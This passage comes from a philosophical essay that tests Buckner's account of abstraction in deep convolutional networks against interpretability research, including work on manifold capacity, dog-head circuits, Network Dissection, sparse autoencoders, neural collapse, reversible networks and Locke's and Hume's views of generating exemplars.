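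Cohen and colleagues also measured the effect of each step. The ReLU usually reduced the radius and the correlation between centres but increased the dimension. Pooling reduced the radius and the dimension but usually increased the correlation, so it made each category more compact while moving the categories closer together. Only the whole sequence of convolution, ReLU and pooling, with trained weights, consistently improved all three measures. This supports Buckner's claim that the operations work together, and may explain why pooling alone achieves so little.

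Other results fit his account less well. Capacity rose only modestly through most layers and then sharply near the end, typically after the last block of convolutions. In AlexNet and VGG-16, the layers after that block are fully connected and do no convolution or pooling. Cohen and colleagues warn that the earlier layers still matter, since capacity depends on several quantities that improve gradually. But the dimension rose in the middle layers before it fell, so a later format is not simpler than an earlier one in every respect.

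Different nuisance variables also lost their influence at different depths. Cohen and colleagues made a second kind of manifold by shifting or slanting a single picture. For shifted copies, the first convolutional layer greatly reduced the manifold's dimension. The radius of these manifolds shrank in the first and final layers and hardly changed in between, whereas the radius of manifolds made from different photographs of one category shrank a little at every stage.

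Categories became separable mainly because their dimension fell, meaning that their members varied in fewer directions, and less because their radius shrank. Cohen and colleagues replaced each category with a ball of the same radius and dimension, and its capacity closely matched that of the original. When they kept the radius at its pixel value and let only the dimension change, the balls still reached 90 per cent of the full capacity in early layers and 55 per cent in the last ones. When they held the dimension fixed instead, capacity improved only slightly. This is closer to DiCarlo and Cox's flat sheets than to a picture in which all chairs end up at nearly the same point.

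Capacity is limited evidence for Buckner's solution to Problem 1. It shows that a boundary exists for the images in the sample, but Cohen and colleagues did not test whether that boundary would classify new images correctly. The network's own classifier also need not use that boundary. So a boundary that tolerates one-pixel shifts may exist even though Azulay and Weiss found that such shifts could change a network's answers.

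### A dog's head from either side

*Statistical Mechanics of Neural Processing of Object Manifolds* (2021) reports that radius and centre correlations also fall across the layers of GoogLeNet. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues studied the same network under the name InceptionV1. They looked for "circuits", small sets of features and the weights that connect them. They define a feature as a direction in a layer's activity, which often coincides with a single unit.

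A simple example is a family of curve detectors in an early layer. Each responds to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels in one orientation. Its input comes mainly from detectors of smaller curves in the layer below. The positive weights form a curve, so the unit in effect detects a short tangent at each point along it. Small curves in the opposite orientation reduce its response. *Curve Circuits* (2021) tested this explanation by building curve detectors with hand-set weights, which approximated the learned detectors.

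The curve detectors fit the hierarchy, since larger shapes are built from smaller ones, but they add no tolerance of rotation. When Olah and colleagues rotated an image that activated one detector, its response faded and the detector for the next orientation responded more strongly. Rotating the image changes which detector in the family is active, just as shifting an image changes which position in a feature map is active.

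A circuit for dog heads does add tolerance. ImageNet has about a hundred breeds of dog, and InceptionV1 has many units devoted to them. The circuit spans four layers and works as follows:

1. Some units respond to parts of a dog's head that faces left, and others to the mirror-image parts of a head that faces right.
2. Over three layers, each side builds up larger patterns, such as a head joined to a neck. The left-facing version of this unit responds only if the head is on the left of the neck.
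3. At each step, negative weights between the two sides let activity on one reduce activity on the other.
4. Units in the last layer have positive weights from both sides, so they respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces.

Olah and colleagues call the last step "unioning over cases". A simplified version with one number for each side shows what the negative weights contribute. Let l be the evidence for a left-facing head and r the evidence for a right-facing one:

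Left = max(0, l − r)

Right = max(0, r − l)

Dog = Left + Right

Dog equals the absolute value of l − r. A left-facing head (l = 1, r = 0) and a right-facing head (l = 0, r = 1) both give Dog = 1, while a jumble of parts from both (l = 1, r = 1) gives 0. A unit that added l and r would give 2 for the jumble and respond to it most strongly. Taking the absolute value is the same fold that separated the two categories of numbers in the earlier example.

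In the real circuit, the negative weights reduce the opposing activity without necessarily cancelling it, and some connections bypass the two sides. Each number is also a map over positions in the image. The final units respond to left-facing and right-facing heads at slightly different positions, so the snouts end up at the same point.

Pooling over positions could not have produced this tolerance, because no shift turns a left-facing head into a right-facing one. Buckner's general description of pooling still fits, since one value represents a set of alternatives, but here the network does this with ordinary weights learned in training. The tolerance also appears at one step rather than growing evenly from layer to layer. The units on each side are highly sensitive to the direction of the head for three layers, and the network drops the distinction only when it joins the two sides.

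The evidence for the union is strong but indirect. It consists of the photographs that most strongly activate the units, artificial images optimised to activate them, and the weights. Olah and colleagues left the more direct test, editing the weights and checking the effect, to later work.

### Cars in dog units

A later layer of InceptionV1 contains a unit that detects cars, with positive weights for windows at the top of its receptive field and wheels at the bottom. *Zoom In An Introduction to Circuits*, a reader's notes on the article, lists the car body as a third part. The unit is a clear case of composition, and its response depends on the rough arrangement of the parts, so windows below wheels would activate it less strongly.

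The next layer has no unit dedicated to cars. The network spreads the car feature over several units that mostly detect dogs, which Olah and colleagues call superposition. They suggest that this saves units, because a layer can have many more directions that are nearly perpendicular to each other than it has units. It works as long as dogs and cars rarely appear together.

Olah and colleagues also found units they call polysemantic, which respond to several unrelated things. One responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They checked whether these share some subtle property and concluded that they do not, because the artificial images that activate the unit contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate patterns.

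Superposition is compatible with Buckner's definition of abstraction, which applies to distances across the whole layer and doesn't require any unit to stand for a single category. A layer can separate two categories even when some of its units respond to both. Suppose a dog activates units 1 and 2, and a car activates units 2 and 3, each with a value of 1. Unit 2 responds equally to both, but the sum u₁ + u₂ − u₃ is 2 for the dog and 0 for the car.

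### Matching units to labels

Olah and colleagues judged by eye what most units detect. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced this judgement with a score. They assembled a collection of images in which people or programs had labelled colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes, mostly pixel by pixel. For each unit, they marked the positions where its response was in the top 0.5 per cent. They then compared the marked region with the region labelled for each concept c, over all the images that have labels of that type:

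overlap = area in both regions ÷ area in either region

Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector for a concept if the overlap between the region where the unit was active and the region labelled with the concept, measured as intersection over union, exceeded 0.04. At that threshold, two regions of the same size share only about 8 per cent of their area. PASCAL VOC used the same kind of measure for boxes around objects such as chairs and required more than 0.5.

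The results fit the predicted hierarchy. In AlexNet, colours and textures dominated the first two layers, and more detectors for parts and objects appeared in the fifth. To check the labels given to units, the researchers showed people the image patches that activated each unit most and asked whether its label described them. Among units that people could interpret, they accepted 71 per cent of the labels in the fifth layer but only 37 per cent in the first, where the collection had few suitable concepts. Networks trained without labelled images developed many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors.

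Bau and colleagues then tested whether random mixtures of units match concepts as well as the units themselves do. They applied a random rotation to the activity of AlexNet's fifth layer, so that each new unit was a mixture of all 256 old ones. The number of concepts with a matching unit fell by 80 per cent. They concluded that training had aligned some concepts with individual units, because otherwise the mixtures would have matched as many concepts.

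The test also shows that a layer can lose most of its recognisable detectors without becoming any less abstract by Buckner's definition. A rotation changes no distances, so the ratio R, the capacity and the radius all stay the same, and the network gives exactly the same answers if the next layer is adjusted to match.

### Freiesleben's objection

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, argues that matches of this kind do not show that networks represent human concepts in single units. On his definition, part of a model represents a concept only if it is active when instances of the concept are present, and only if removing or altering it removes or alters the concept's role in the model's predictions.

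Freiesleben thinks the evidence for the first condition is weak. Even the best units in Network Dissection overlap with their concept by only about 30 per cent, and Bau and colleagues list a score of 0.293 on their project page for a unit that matches trains. He objects that they gave no reason for setting the threshold for a match at 0.04. Only a small fraction of units exceeded it in ResNet, the network with the most detectors. Only about a quarter of the concepts had any matching unit, while "airplane" had up to 37. He also distrusts the artificial images that Olah and colleagues used, because they change with the starting point and exact objective used to generate them, and because people tend to find familiar things in ambiguous pictures.

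The low scores are partly due to the method. A unit counts as active at only 0.5 per cent of positions, so if a concept covers 5 per cent of them, the overlap cannot exceed about 0.1. Bau and colleagues also report that changing the threshold changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. A unit with low overlap can still be a useful detector. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied a VGG-16 network trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. None of its training labels named an airplane, but one unit overlapped with airplanes by 9 per cent. A simple cut-off on that unit's response distinguished airplanes from other objects in ImageNet with 85.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

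On the second condition, Freiesleben cites *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), which tested the effect of removing units. It reported that highly selective units are crucial for recognising specific classes, contrary to an earlier claim that they may be unimportant or even harmful. Freiesleben considers the effect small, since the average loss on the affected class was about 8 per cent, though it reached 50 per cent in one extreme case. He infers that removing all 37 airplane units would probably do little harm.

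The 2020 experiments, which he does not discuss, make that inference doubtful. Bau and colleagues set chosen units in the last convolutional layer to zero without retraining and tested how well the network distinguished each type of scene from all the others. The table gives the results for ski resorts.

| Units removed, out of 512 | Accuracy on "ski resort" (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|
| None | 81.4% |
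| 4 most important | 64.0% |
| 20 most important | 53.5% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% |

Removing the 20 most important units only reduced accuracy across all 365 scenes from 53.3 to 52.6 per cent. The four most important units detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Other scenes gave similar results. Removing each scene's 20 most important units left an average accuracy of 53.0 per cent on that scene.

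A small group of units can therefore be necessary for a category. But the researchers chose the 20 units for their effect on the scene rather than for their match with a label, and no single unit was decisive. The results also do not show that the snow unit plays the role of snow in the network's predictions. Freiesleben's conclusion about single units still holds, though he probably underestimates how much it matters to remove a few well-chosen units. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, argues more broadly that the evidence does not justify a general belief that units, layers or weights stand for individual aspects of what a network models.

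None of this counts directly against Buckner, who, as Freiesleben notes, does not claim that networks store their abstractions in single units or that the abstractions are human concepts. Freiesleben thinks networks probably learn some human concepts and some that people do not use, such as textures typical of sweaters.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) distinguish two uses of "feature". Researchers use the word both for something inside a network, such as a unit or a direction, and for a property of the input, such as a curve. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content. Freiesleben's argument about single units concerns vehicles, while whether networks learn human concepts is a question about content. For Buckner, a category representation requires a vehicle that lets a network treat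 different chairs alike, but that vehicle can be a unit, a direction or a region of a layer's similarity space. Evidence that no unit is dedicated to chairs therefore does not show that the network has no representation of them.

### Sparse autoencoders

If categories and parts correspond to directions rather than units, researchers need a way to find the directions. Much recent work uses sparse autoencoders, small networks that re-describe a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) describes the usual form. If h is the activity of a layer with n units, the autoencoder computes

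z = max(0, W(h − b))

and then tries to rebuild h from z with a second set of weights. Here z has many more entries than h, W is a learned matrix and b a learned vector. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises the total size of z, so that only a few entries are active for any one image. Ideally, each entry then responds to one kind of thing, and a unit that mixes cats and cars becomes several separate entries.

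The method began with language models, and most of its applications to images involve vision transformers. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains autoencoders on a network's activity for single image patches and treats each feature as a hypothesis to test by intervention. This partly meets Freiesleben's second condition, since it tests what a feature does as well as what activates it. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports meaningful features in DINOv2, and reports that such features can help with images unlike those in the training set and can steer what an image generator produces.

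Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied sparse autoencoders to a ConvNeXt convolutional network trained to tell types of aircraft apart. Several features from the network's final stage matched recognisable aircraft structures. Sharma then blurred the relevant image patches or suppressed the features, and measured the change in the network's scores and confidence. The features were only partly interpretable. Some also responded to unrelated things, and they located the structures only coarsely.

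Extracted features also need careful interpretation. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* warns that the usual method, inspecting the images that activate a feature most, may fail when the feature does not depend on any one place in the image. *CFM* (2026) notes that features extracted from CLIP, a network trained on images with captions, may not match human categories well, even when the autoencoder learns them at several levels of detail. To address this, it encodes each image patch separately and smooths the activity across similar patches. This brings the features closer to human categories, but partly by changing the activity under study.

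The list of features also depends on the researcher's choices. Williams and colleagues discuss "feature splitting", in which different settings of the autoencoder yield fewer, broader features or more numerous, finer ones. They doubt that there is one true list, though researchers often treat splitting as a sign that they have not yet found it. They propose judging a list by how well it supports explanation, prediction and intervention. Splitting is less troubling for an account of abstraction, which does not need a single correct level. Locke's child, for example, had an idea of man and a more general idea of animal.

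### Simpler categories in richer layers

Buckner's account amounts to a kind of hierarchical simplification, and trained networks clearly have the hierarchy. Colours and textures are detected in earlier layers than parts and objects, small curves earlier than large ones, and wheels earlier than cars. In the scene classifier from 2020, the number of units matching object parts peaked two layers before the number matching whole objects.

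The categories' manifolds become smaller and vary in fewer directions, but the layers' features as a whole are not simplified in this way. The last convolutional layer of the same classifier still has units that match 12 materials and 8 colours, alongside 51 objects and 22 parts. Sparse autoencoders need many more features than there are units. Some of the features are also ones that a person would not have expected. Olah and colleagues found early units that respond to fine detail on one side and a smooth area on the other, which may help to mark the edge of an object against a blurred background.

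The rise in dimension in the middle layers also suggests that a network describes an image in more ways before it groups images more simply. For example, InceptionV1 builds separate detectors for left-facing and right-facing dogs, then joins them.

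## Discarded, retained and regenerated information

Buckner's solutions to his two problems are in tension. He relies on max-pooling to leave out irrelevant detail when he explains how a system gets from conflicting exemplars to a whole category. He then explains how the mind produces exemplars that can stand for a category by proposing that a system could run its transformations "in reverse". If learning has unfolded the crumpled sheets, the system could fold them up again, and each point in the region for triangles would return to a triangle with its own size, position and tilt. This works only if the point's location still depends on size, position and tilt, which are the kind of detail max-pooling is supposed to leave out.

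Buckner acknowledges that folding paper loses nothing, whereas a network that saves memory and computation by simplifying must lose something. He replies that the late layers keep more than the word "subtraction" suggests, and that other methods can fill in the rest. How good this reply is depends partly on what it means to discard information.

### Information and format

Achille and Soatto define discarding in terms of mutual information. The mutual information of two variables, I(a; b), is the amount by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other, and it is zero if they are independent. Let x be the input, y the right answer, n a nuisance and z the representation. Then z is sufficient if I(z; y) = I(x; y), and invariant to the nuisance if I(z; n) = 0. A representation with both properties has discarded the nuisance and kept everything that bears on the answer. For any sufficient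 representation and any nuisance, they prove that

I(z; n) ≤ I(z; x) − I(x; y)

Suppose each image shows a chair or a table in one of eight positions, and all sixteen combinations are equally likely. An image then contains 4 bits of information, 1 about the category and 3 about the position. A representation that keeps all 4 bits can contain up to 4 − 1 = 3 bits about position. A sufficient representation that keeps only 1 bit contains nothing about position.

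The result clarifies the role of pooling. A pooling layer has fewer values than the layer below, which can limit how much information gets through. If the smaller layer is still sufficient, the upper limit on its information about nuisances is also lower. Achille and Soatto also prove that the last layer in a chain is the least sensitive to nuisances, provided that it is sufficient. They warn against adding layers indefinitely, because deeper networks are harder to train to reach sufficiency. They also note that the early layers often drop the most information, while the final layers let most of it through. Cohen and colleagues found that categories became separable mainly near the end, so losing information and separating categories may happen at different depths.

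Achille and Soatto point out that any one-to-one recoding of a representation preserves its sufficiency and its invariance. Suppose one code numbers the sixteen images so that chairs get 0 to 7 and tables get 8 to 15, while another gives chairs the even numbers and tables the odd ones, both in order of position. Both codes keep all 4 bits, but a single cut-off separates chairs from tables only in the first. In the first code, a change of position moves the number by 3 on average, and swapping a chair for a table in the same position moves it by 8, so the ratio R is about 0.38. In the second, the two distances are 6 and 1, so R is 6. The first code is therefore much more abstract by Buckner's definition, although the two are equal by any measure of information.

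Some researchers include the loss of information in their definition of abstraction. Gain and Siegelmann (2019), in *Abstraction Mechanisms Predict Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, adopt the idea from neuroscience that abstraction compresses information and retains only what is relevant. Locke's subtraction fits that description well. Buckner's 2018 definition mentions only tolerance, so it leaves open whether an abstract format has lost information.

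### Collapse in the last layer

Some networks come close to discarding every difference within a category, at least for the images they trained on. Engineers often continue training after a network classifies every training image correctly, because the error measure can keep falling as the network assigns higher probabilities to the right answers. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what happens to the last layer before the classifier during this period. They trained 480 networks, using three architectures, seven image collections and many learning rates, and found the same four changes, which they call neural collapse:

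- The activity for each training image moves towards the average for its category.
- The category averages move towards a symmetrical arrangement, in which they are equally far from their common centre and every pair is separated by the same angle, the largest possible. The cosine of this angle is −1/(C − 1) for C categories, which gives 120 degrees for three categories and about 96 for ten.
- The classifier's weights for each category line up with the average for that category.
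- The network's answer becomes the category whose average is nearest.

In this limit R is zero for every nuisance, and each category manifold is a single point. A chair seen from the front and a chair seen from above produce the same activity, so running the network backwards could not recover the view. The symmetry also removes differences in how similar categories are to one another, so the average for cats is no closer to the average for dogs than to the average for trucks.

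Collapse is weaker evidence of discarding than it appears, because the differences within a category shrink towards zero without necessarily reaching it. If one layer divides every such difference by 1,000, a later layer can multiply it by 1,000 again, unless noise or rounding has swamped it. Papyan and colleagues also measured only the last layer, and only on training images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) confirms the collapse on training images but reports that it does not hold on test images for a ResNet18, a convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10. This matters for Buckner's account because a category includes members that the network was not trained on. Papyan and colleagues argue that collapse improves generalisation, but a network could also make errors by ignoring too much.

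### Networks that lose nothing

Many researchers had assumed that deep networks succeed because they progressively discard irrelevant variation, partly because it is hard to recover a photograph from the late layers of an ordinary network. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, tested the assumption by building a convolutional network that cannot discard anything before its final readout. Each block divides its input into two halves, a and b, and computes

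a′ = b

b′ = a + F(b)

where F is a series of convolutions and ReLUs. To go backwards, one recovers b from a′, computes F(b) again and subtracts it from b′. Suppose a = 3, b = 5 and F(b) = max(0, b − 1). The new pair is (5, 7), and going back gives 7 − 4 = 3. F need not be reversible, since the block only ever computes it forwards.

Pooling and strides would lose information, so Jacobsen and colleagues rearranged the values instead. The four values in each two-by-two block move to the same position in four smaller maps, so the total number of values stays the same. The table compares their network's ImageNet results with those of two ordinary networks.

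| Network | Error on ImageNet | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 24.7% | 26 million |
| RevNet | 25.2% | 28 million |
| i-RevNet, larger version | 24.7% | 181 million |
| i-RevNet, smaller version | 26.7% | 29 million |

The smaller version was 1.5 percentage points less accurate than RevNet, and the larger one matched ResNet's accuracy but had about seven times as many weights. When the researchers ran the smaller network forwards and then backwards on ImageNet photographs, the average reconstruction error was about three parts in a million.

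Every layer of this network contains the same information about the photograph, so by Achille and Soatto's measure its late layers are no more invariant than the pixels. Yet the categories became easier to separate with depth. Jacobsen and colleagues trained two simple classifiers on the activity of each block for 100 ImageNet categories, one that drew flat boundaries between categories and one that gave each image the category of its nearest neighbour. Both became steadily more accurate in deeper layers, with a jump over the last three. In the final layer, accuracy dropped significantly only when they kept 200 or fewer of the directions in which activity varied most.

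The network retained the nuisance information, but most kinds of change hardly altered the representation, so this information made little difference to distances. For a typical photograph, about 1,000 of more than 150,000 directions accounted for 80 per cent of the network's total response to small changes in the input, and 10,000 accounted for 97 per cent.

This is the best evidence that subtraction is the wrong model of what makes a format abstract. The late layers are more abstract in Buckner's sense because the distances between representations have changed, almost literally as if the network had unfolded a sheet without tearing it. But the network does this without max-pooling, which Buckner proposed as the mechanism for leaving information out. It loses information only at the end, when it averages over positions and computes a score for each category.

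### Position and size at deeper stages

Other evidence concerns how easily a simple readout can use the information that remains. Hong, Yamins, Majaj and DiCarlo (2016) recorded from two areas of the macaque visual cortex: V4, an intermediate area, and the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a later stage in the pathway for recognising objects. Their test images showed 64 objects from eight categories, including chairs, in varying positions, sizes and poses against unrelated backgrounds. As expected, linear readouts of IT activity identified the category better than readouts of V4, but they also gave better estimates of position, size and pose. A deep network trained only to categorise photographs showed the same pattern, and its top hidden layer gave the best readouts of every property tested.

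Buckner makes this finding central to his solution to Problem 2. It suggests that category training can make nuisance information more usable, even though the training does not reward the network for keeping it. His intuitive explanation is that any property of an object is easier to represent after representing the object itself. For example, a system has to pick out a chair in a cluttered room before it can locate it, because the chair's position is not the position of any particular patch of brown.

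Buckner goes too far when he adds that a point in a late layer appears to contain more information about nuisances, such as position, than anyone can recover from the raw input. In a simple chain of layers, no layer can contain more information about position than the pixels do. Hong and colleagues showed that a linear readout can recover more of that information from later layers, which is a result about the information's format rather than its amount. This is still enough for Buckner's account, since a system that generates exemplars needs information in a form it can use.

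*Rotation Equivariance in Primate IT Cortex* (2024) notes that people and other primates can tell how an object is turned as well as what it is, so a theory on which vision ignores such changes cannot be complete. There is also some evidence that information is lost. *Emergence of transformation-tolerant representations of visual objects in rat lateral extrastriate cortex* reports that information about brightness declined along a series of areas in the rat's visual cortex, while object information that held across views increased.

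*Orthogonal Representations of Object Shape and Category in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that, in human visual cortex, the score for shape fell from 18 to 10 per cent between an early area and a late one, while the score for category rose from −6 to 40 per cent. These scores reflect how well each property explains which images produce similar activity. A lower score means that shape counts for less in the overall distances between activity patterns, but a readout might still be able to recover it. The reversible network is an extreme example of this.

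### Abstraction as alignment

On the definition that Yang and colleagues take from neuroscience, a representation can become abstract without losing anything. They use it in a mathematical theory of how abstraction develops during training. Let α be their cosine, which compares the direction from circles to squares in red with the same direction in blue. Let s be +1 for squares and −1 for circles, and let c be +1 for red and −1 for blue. Leaving out what all four classes share, the average activity for a class is

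s·**a** + c·**b** + s·c·**d**

Here **a** is the effect of shape, **b** the effect of colour and **d** the interaction between them, and the theory takes the three to be perpendicular. The difference between the shapes is 2**a** + 2**d** in red and 2**a** − 2**d** in blue, so

α = (|**a**|² − |**d**|²) ÷ (|**a**|² + |**d**|²)

The colour term **b** has dropped out, so even perfect alignment does not imply tolerance for colour. If **d** is zero and **b** is three times as long as **a**, then α is 1, but changing the colour moves the representation three times as far as changing the shape, so R for colour is 3. High tolerance for colour does imply well-aligned shape directions, because α is never below 1 − 2R² in this setting. Alignment is therefore the weaker requirement, and a system can meet it while keeping colour fully readable.

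The theory starts with a network that has one hidden layer and no nonlinear function, because its mathematics can be solved exactly. Yang and colleagues assume that the readout is always the best one for the current features, and that the inputs and the target outputs have the structure just described. Let ν be |**d**|² ÷ |**a**|², the strength of the interaction relative to shape. By the end of training, α reaches

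α = (1 − √(νₓ ν_y)) ÷ (1 + √(νₓ ν_y))

where νₓ belongs to the inputs and ν_y to the targets. Alignment is perfect if either has no interaction, as when the targets simply give the shape and the colour. With νₓ = 0.39 and ν_y = 0.08, α ends at 0.70. If the weights start very small, α can climb close to 1 and stay there for a long time before it settles at its final value.

For a network with L hidden layers that grow in step, Yang and colleagues prove that the last one ends training at

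artanh α = (artanh αₓ + L · artanh α_y) ÷ (L + 1)

where artanh is a function that stretches the scale near 1. If α is 0.38 for the inputs and 0.75 for the targets, one hidden layer ends at 0.60 and eight layers end at 0.72. More layers would bring α closer to 0.75 but never above it. Within one network, α also rises steadily from layer to layer on the stretched scale. Depth helps only if the targets are better aligned than the inputs.

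This is consistent with Buckner's view that depth is valuable, but the reason is different. A linear network cannot unfold anything, and adding linear layers does not let it compute any new kind of function. Depth improves alignment here because of how training changes the weights.

### What a nonlinear step does to alignment

Yang and colleagues then add nonlinear functions to a network with one very wide hidden layer. They prove that applying a ReLU, a leaky ReLU or the S-shaped function erf multiplies α by a factor between 0 and 1. The nonlinear step therefore either weakens positive alignment or leaves it unchanged.

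For example, one unit could compute ReLU(s + c) and another ReLU(s − c).

| Class | Before the ReLU | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Red square | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Red circle | (0, −2) | (0, 0) |
| Blue square | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Blue circle | (−2, 0) | (0, 0) |

Before the ReLU, the difference between square and circle is (2, 2) in both colours, so α is 1. Afterwards the difference is (2, 0) in red and (0, 2) in blue, so α is 0, and a readout trained only on red shapes would fail on blue ones. Tolerance to colour improves, with R for colour falling from 1 to about 0.71, because the ReLU merges the red and blue circles. A flat boundary can still separate the shapes, since the two values add up to 2 for squares and 0 for circles.

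The theorem therefore does not contradict Buckner's view that nonlinear steps help to produce abstract formats. He understands abstraction as tolerance, and the same step can raise tolerance while lowering alignment. The theorem also covers functions that act on one unit at a time, whereas Buckner says that pooling, which combines several units, leaves out detail. It compares activity immediately before and after a single step. A network without nonlinear steps might have better-aligned directions, but it could not separate tangled categories. A conflict would arise only if someone defined abstraction as alignment and kept Buckner's claim that each nonlinear step adds to abstraction.

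The activation function also affects the course of training. With erf, the results stay close to those for the linear network. With a ReLU, alignment depends more on the inputs and less on the targets. Under some further simplifying assumptions, training reaches perfect alignment only if νₓ is no greater than 1, even if the targets have no interaction.

Yang and colleagues tested the predictions on small convolutional networks, using 4,000 pictures of red or blue cubes and spheres that varied in size, orientation and background colour. Final alignment was higher in networks with more layers, and in the deepest network it rose from early layers to late ones. They then studied two large transformers, DINOv3 for images and Google's Gemma 4 for language, which both use GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU. They removed the GELU from one block at a time and measured alignment in that block's output.

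In DINOv3, removing the function improved or preserved the alignment of shape at every layer. The Gemma 4 test covered 18 pairs of languages, such as English and Spanish, with 80 word pairs each, and measured how well the differences between a word and its translation lined up. Removing the function from the last block raised the average cosine from 0.207 to 0.242, and all 18 language pairs improved. A readout trained on half the word pairs classified the other half with 95.3 per cent accuracy, up from 94.4 per cent with the function in place. Accuracy dropped for only one language pair, French and Spanish. The gains are consistent but small, and they concern what can be read from the network's activity. They do not show that the network would work better without the function.

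The theory predicts greater alignment in later areas of the brain. Yang and colleagues tested this on a public version of Hong and colleagues' recordings, using four categories that cross two properties. Animals and tables have limbs while fruits and boats do not, and animals and fruits are natural while tables and boats are not. They compared 88 recording sites in V4 with 88 drawn at random from the 168 in IT. The cosine was higher in IT by 0.68 for both properties. A readout trained to detect limbs among natural things and tested on artificial ones, or the reverse, was right 59.9 per cent of the time in IT and 37.1 per cent in V4. For naturalness, the figures were 65.5 and 38.9 per cent.

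The difference between the areas is large, but the readouts from IT were only moderately better than guessing, and those from V4 were worse than guessing because the V4 directions tended to disagree. The test also used only four categories and two monkeys, one of which supplied only 18 of the V4 sites. Together with the earlier analysis of position and size, it suggests that IT can gain alignment without giving up nuisance information. Buckner needs both to explain how a system can move from exemplars to abstract categories and back.

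### From category back to exemplar

Ordinary networks lose some information between lower and higher layers. If a network pools the map for a vertical bar over its left and right halves, it gets (1, 0) whether the bar was in column 1 or column 2. A system that redraws the bar from those two numbers has to guess the column.

Buckner describes a second kind of error, which comes from undoing convolutions. The usual method is a transposed convolution, which writes a copy of the filter into a larger grid for every value in the smaller one. Suppose the small grid is the row 1, 1, 1, the filter is three 1s and the stride is two. Neighbouring copies overlap in one position, so the result is 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 1. The even row has become uneven, and in two dimensions the unevenness forms a checkerboard. Augustus Odena, Vincent Dumoulin and Chris Olah examined these patterns in 2016. Buckner notes that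 engineers can reduce such errors by adding general assumptions, for example that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar contrast, or by training extra layers to reconstruct plausible detail.

His main example of success is a 2015 network by Alexey Dosovitskiy, Jost Tobias Springenberg and Thomas Brox that generates pictures of chairs. It can draw similar chairs in many presentations and produce a series of new chairs that lie between two given ones. This answers Brooks's complaint about chairs by generating the variety that makes them hard to recognise.

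He also cites a method for repainting photographs by Leon Gatys, Alexander Ecker and Matthias Bethge (2016). They used a network trained only to recognise objects. For each layer, they recorded how strongly the responses of each pair of filters, i and j, went together over all positions p:

Gᵢⱼ = Σₚ Fᵢ(p) Fⱼ(p)

The sum discards the positions of patterns in the picture but preserves which ones occur together, which captures much of what people mean by an artist's style. They then produced an image whose late-layer activity matched a photograph of buildings and whose correlations matched a Van Gogh painting. Style is a nuisance for a network that has to recognise buildings, so the result is good evidence that such a network retains usable information about nuisances.

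This method is weaker evidence about Problem 2, because it starts from one particular photograph and one particular painting, whereas Berkeley's geometer starts from the general idea of a triangle and needs an example. Turning a stored point back into the image it came from is closer to memory than to producing an example from a general idea, and the difference matters even for a network that can run exactly backwards. Jacobsen and colleagues mixed the representations of two images in varying proportions and ran i-RevNet in reverse on each mixture. Most of the intermediate images were recognisable, and some changes, such as turning an object in depth, were fairly smooth, but the images were noisy. Reversible transformations therefore do not guarantee that every point between two exemplars corresponds to a good exemplar.

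### A separately trained generator

Critics can object that the generator is usually another network with its own training, so its pictures of chairs show what that second network has learned and provide little evidence about whether recognition can run backwards. The generator must supply any details the recognising network has lost from its own weights. In the extreme case of neural collapse, the recognising network passes on only the category, so all the variety among the chairs comes from the generator.

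The objection succeeds against one of Buckner's claims. He describes Locke's approach and Hume's as mathematically "two sides of the same coin", which suggests that a system that learns to abstract can also reverse the process without further learning. The reversible network can do this because its inverse uses the same weights, but it has no max-pooling, the mechanism Buckner credits with subtraction. A single chain of layers cannot provide both max-pooling and exact reversal.

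Buckner's empiricism is in less danger, because a generator that learns from pictures by general-purpose methods needs no innate idea of a chair. Even if the mind had to learn abstraction and generation separately, it could learn both from experience. A separate generator might even suit Hume, who thought an idea is general because of an acquired habit of calling up examples.

The generated exemplars may not be suitable for reasoning. Someone who claims that the three angles of a triangle are always equal needs to think of a scalene triangle to notice the mistake. Unusual examples are often the most useful for testing a general claim, but a generator trained on ordinary chairs will tend to produce ordinary chairs. Buckner raised this worry about Euclid and Riemann when he asked how reasoners can know that their examples are varied enough. Generating plausible new chairs shows that a system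 can produce exemplars of a category, but not that it will produce the one that would expose a mistake.

### Weiskopf on imagination

In *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, Buckner says the imagination produces exemplars and uses Hume's account of that faculty to answer two challenges from Fodor. The Instantiation Problem is to explain how the mind produces the right idea when an association requires it, as when the idea of a bell leads to the idea of food. The Compositionality Problem is to explain how the mind combines familiar ideas into new ones, such as Hume's city with golden streets and ruby walls. For the first, Buckner appeals to generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images while another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. For the second, he appeals to transformers that generate images from written descriptions.

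The philosopher Daniel Weiskopf doubts both answers. In *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver*, he accepts that an adversarial network can turn a general representation of bells into a picture of a particular bell, and that this is one form of imagination. But Fodor asked how the idea of a bell leads to the idea of food. A single idea of a bell contains no record of what has accompanied bells in the past, so inspecting it cannot reveal what should come next. Fodor wanted to know how past associations affect present thought, and a network that draws bells does not explain that.

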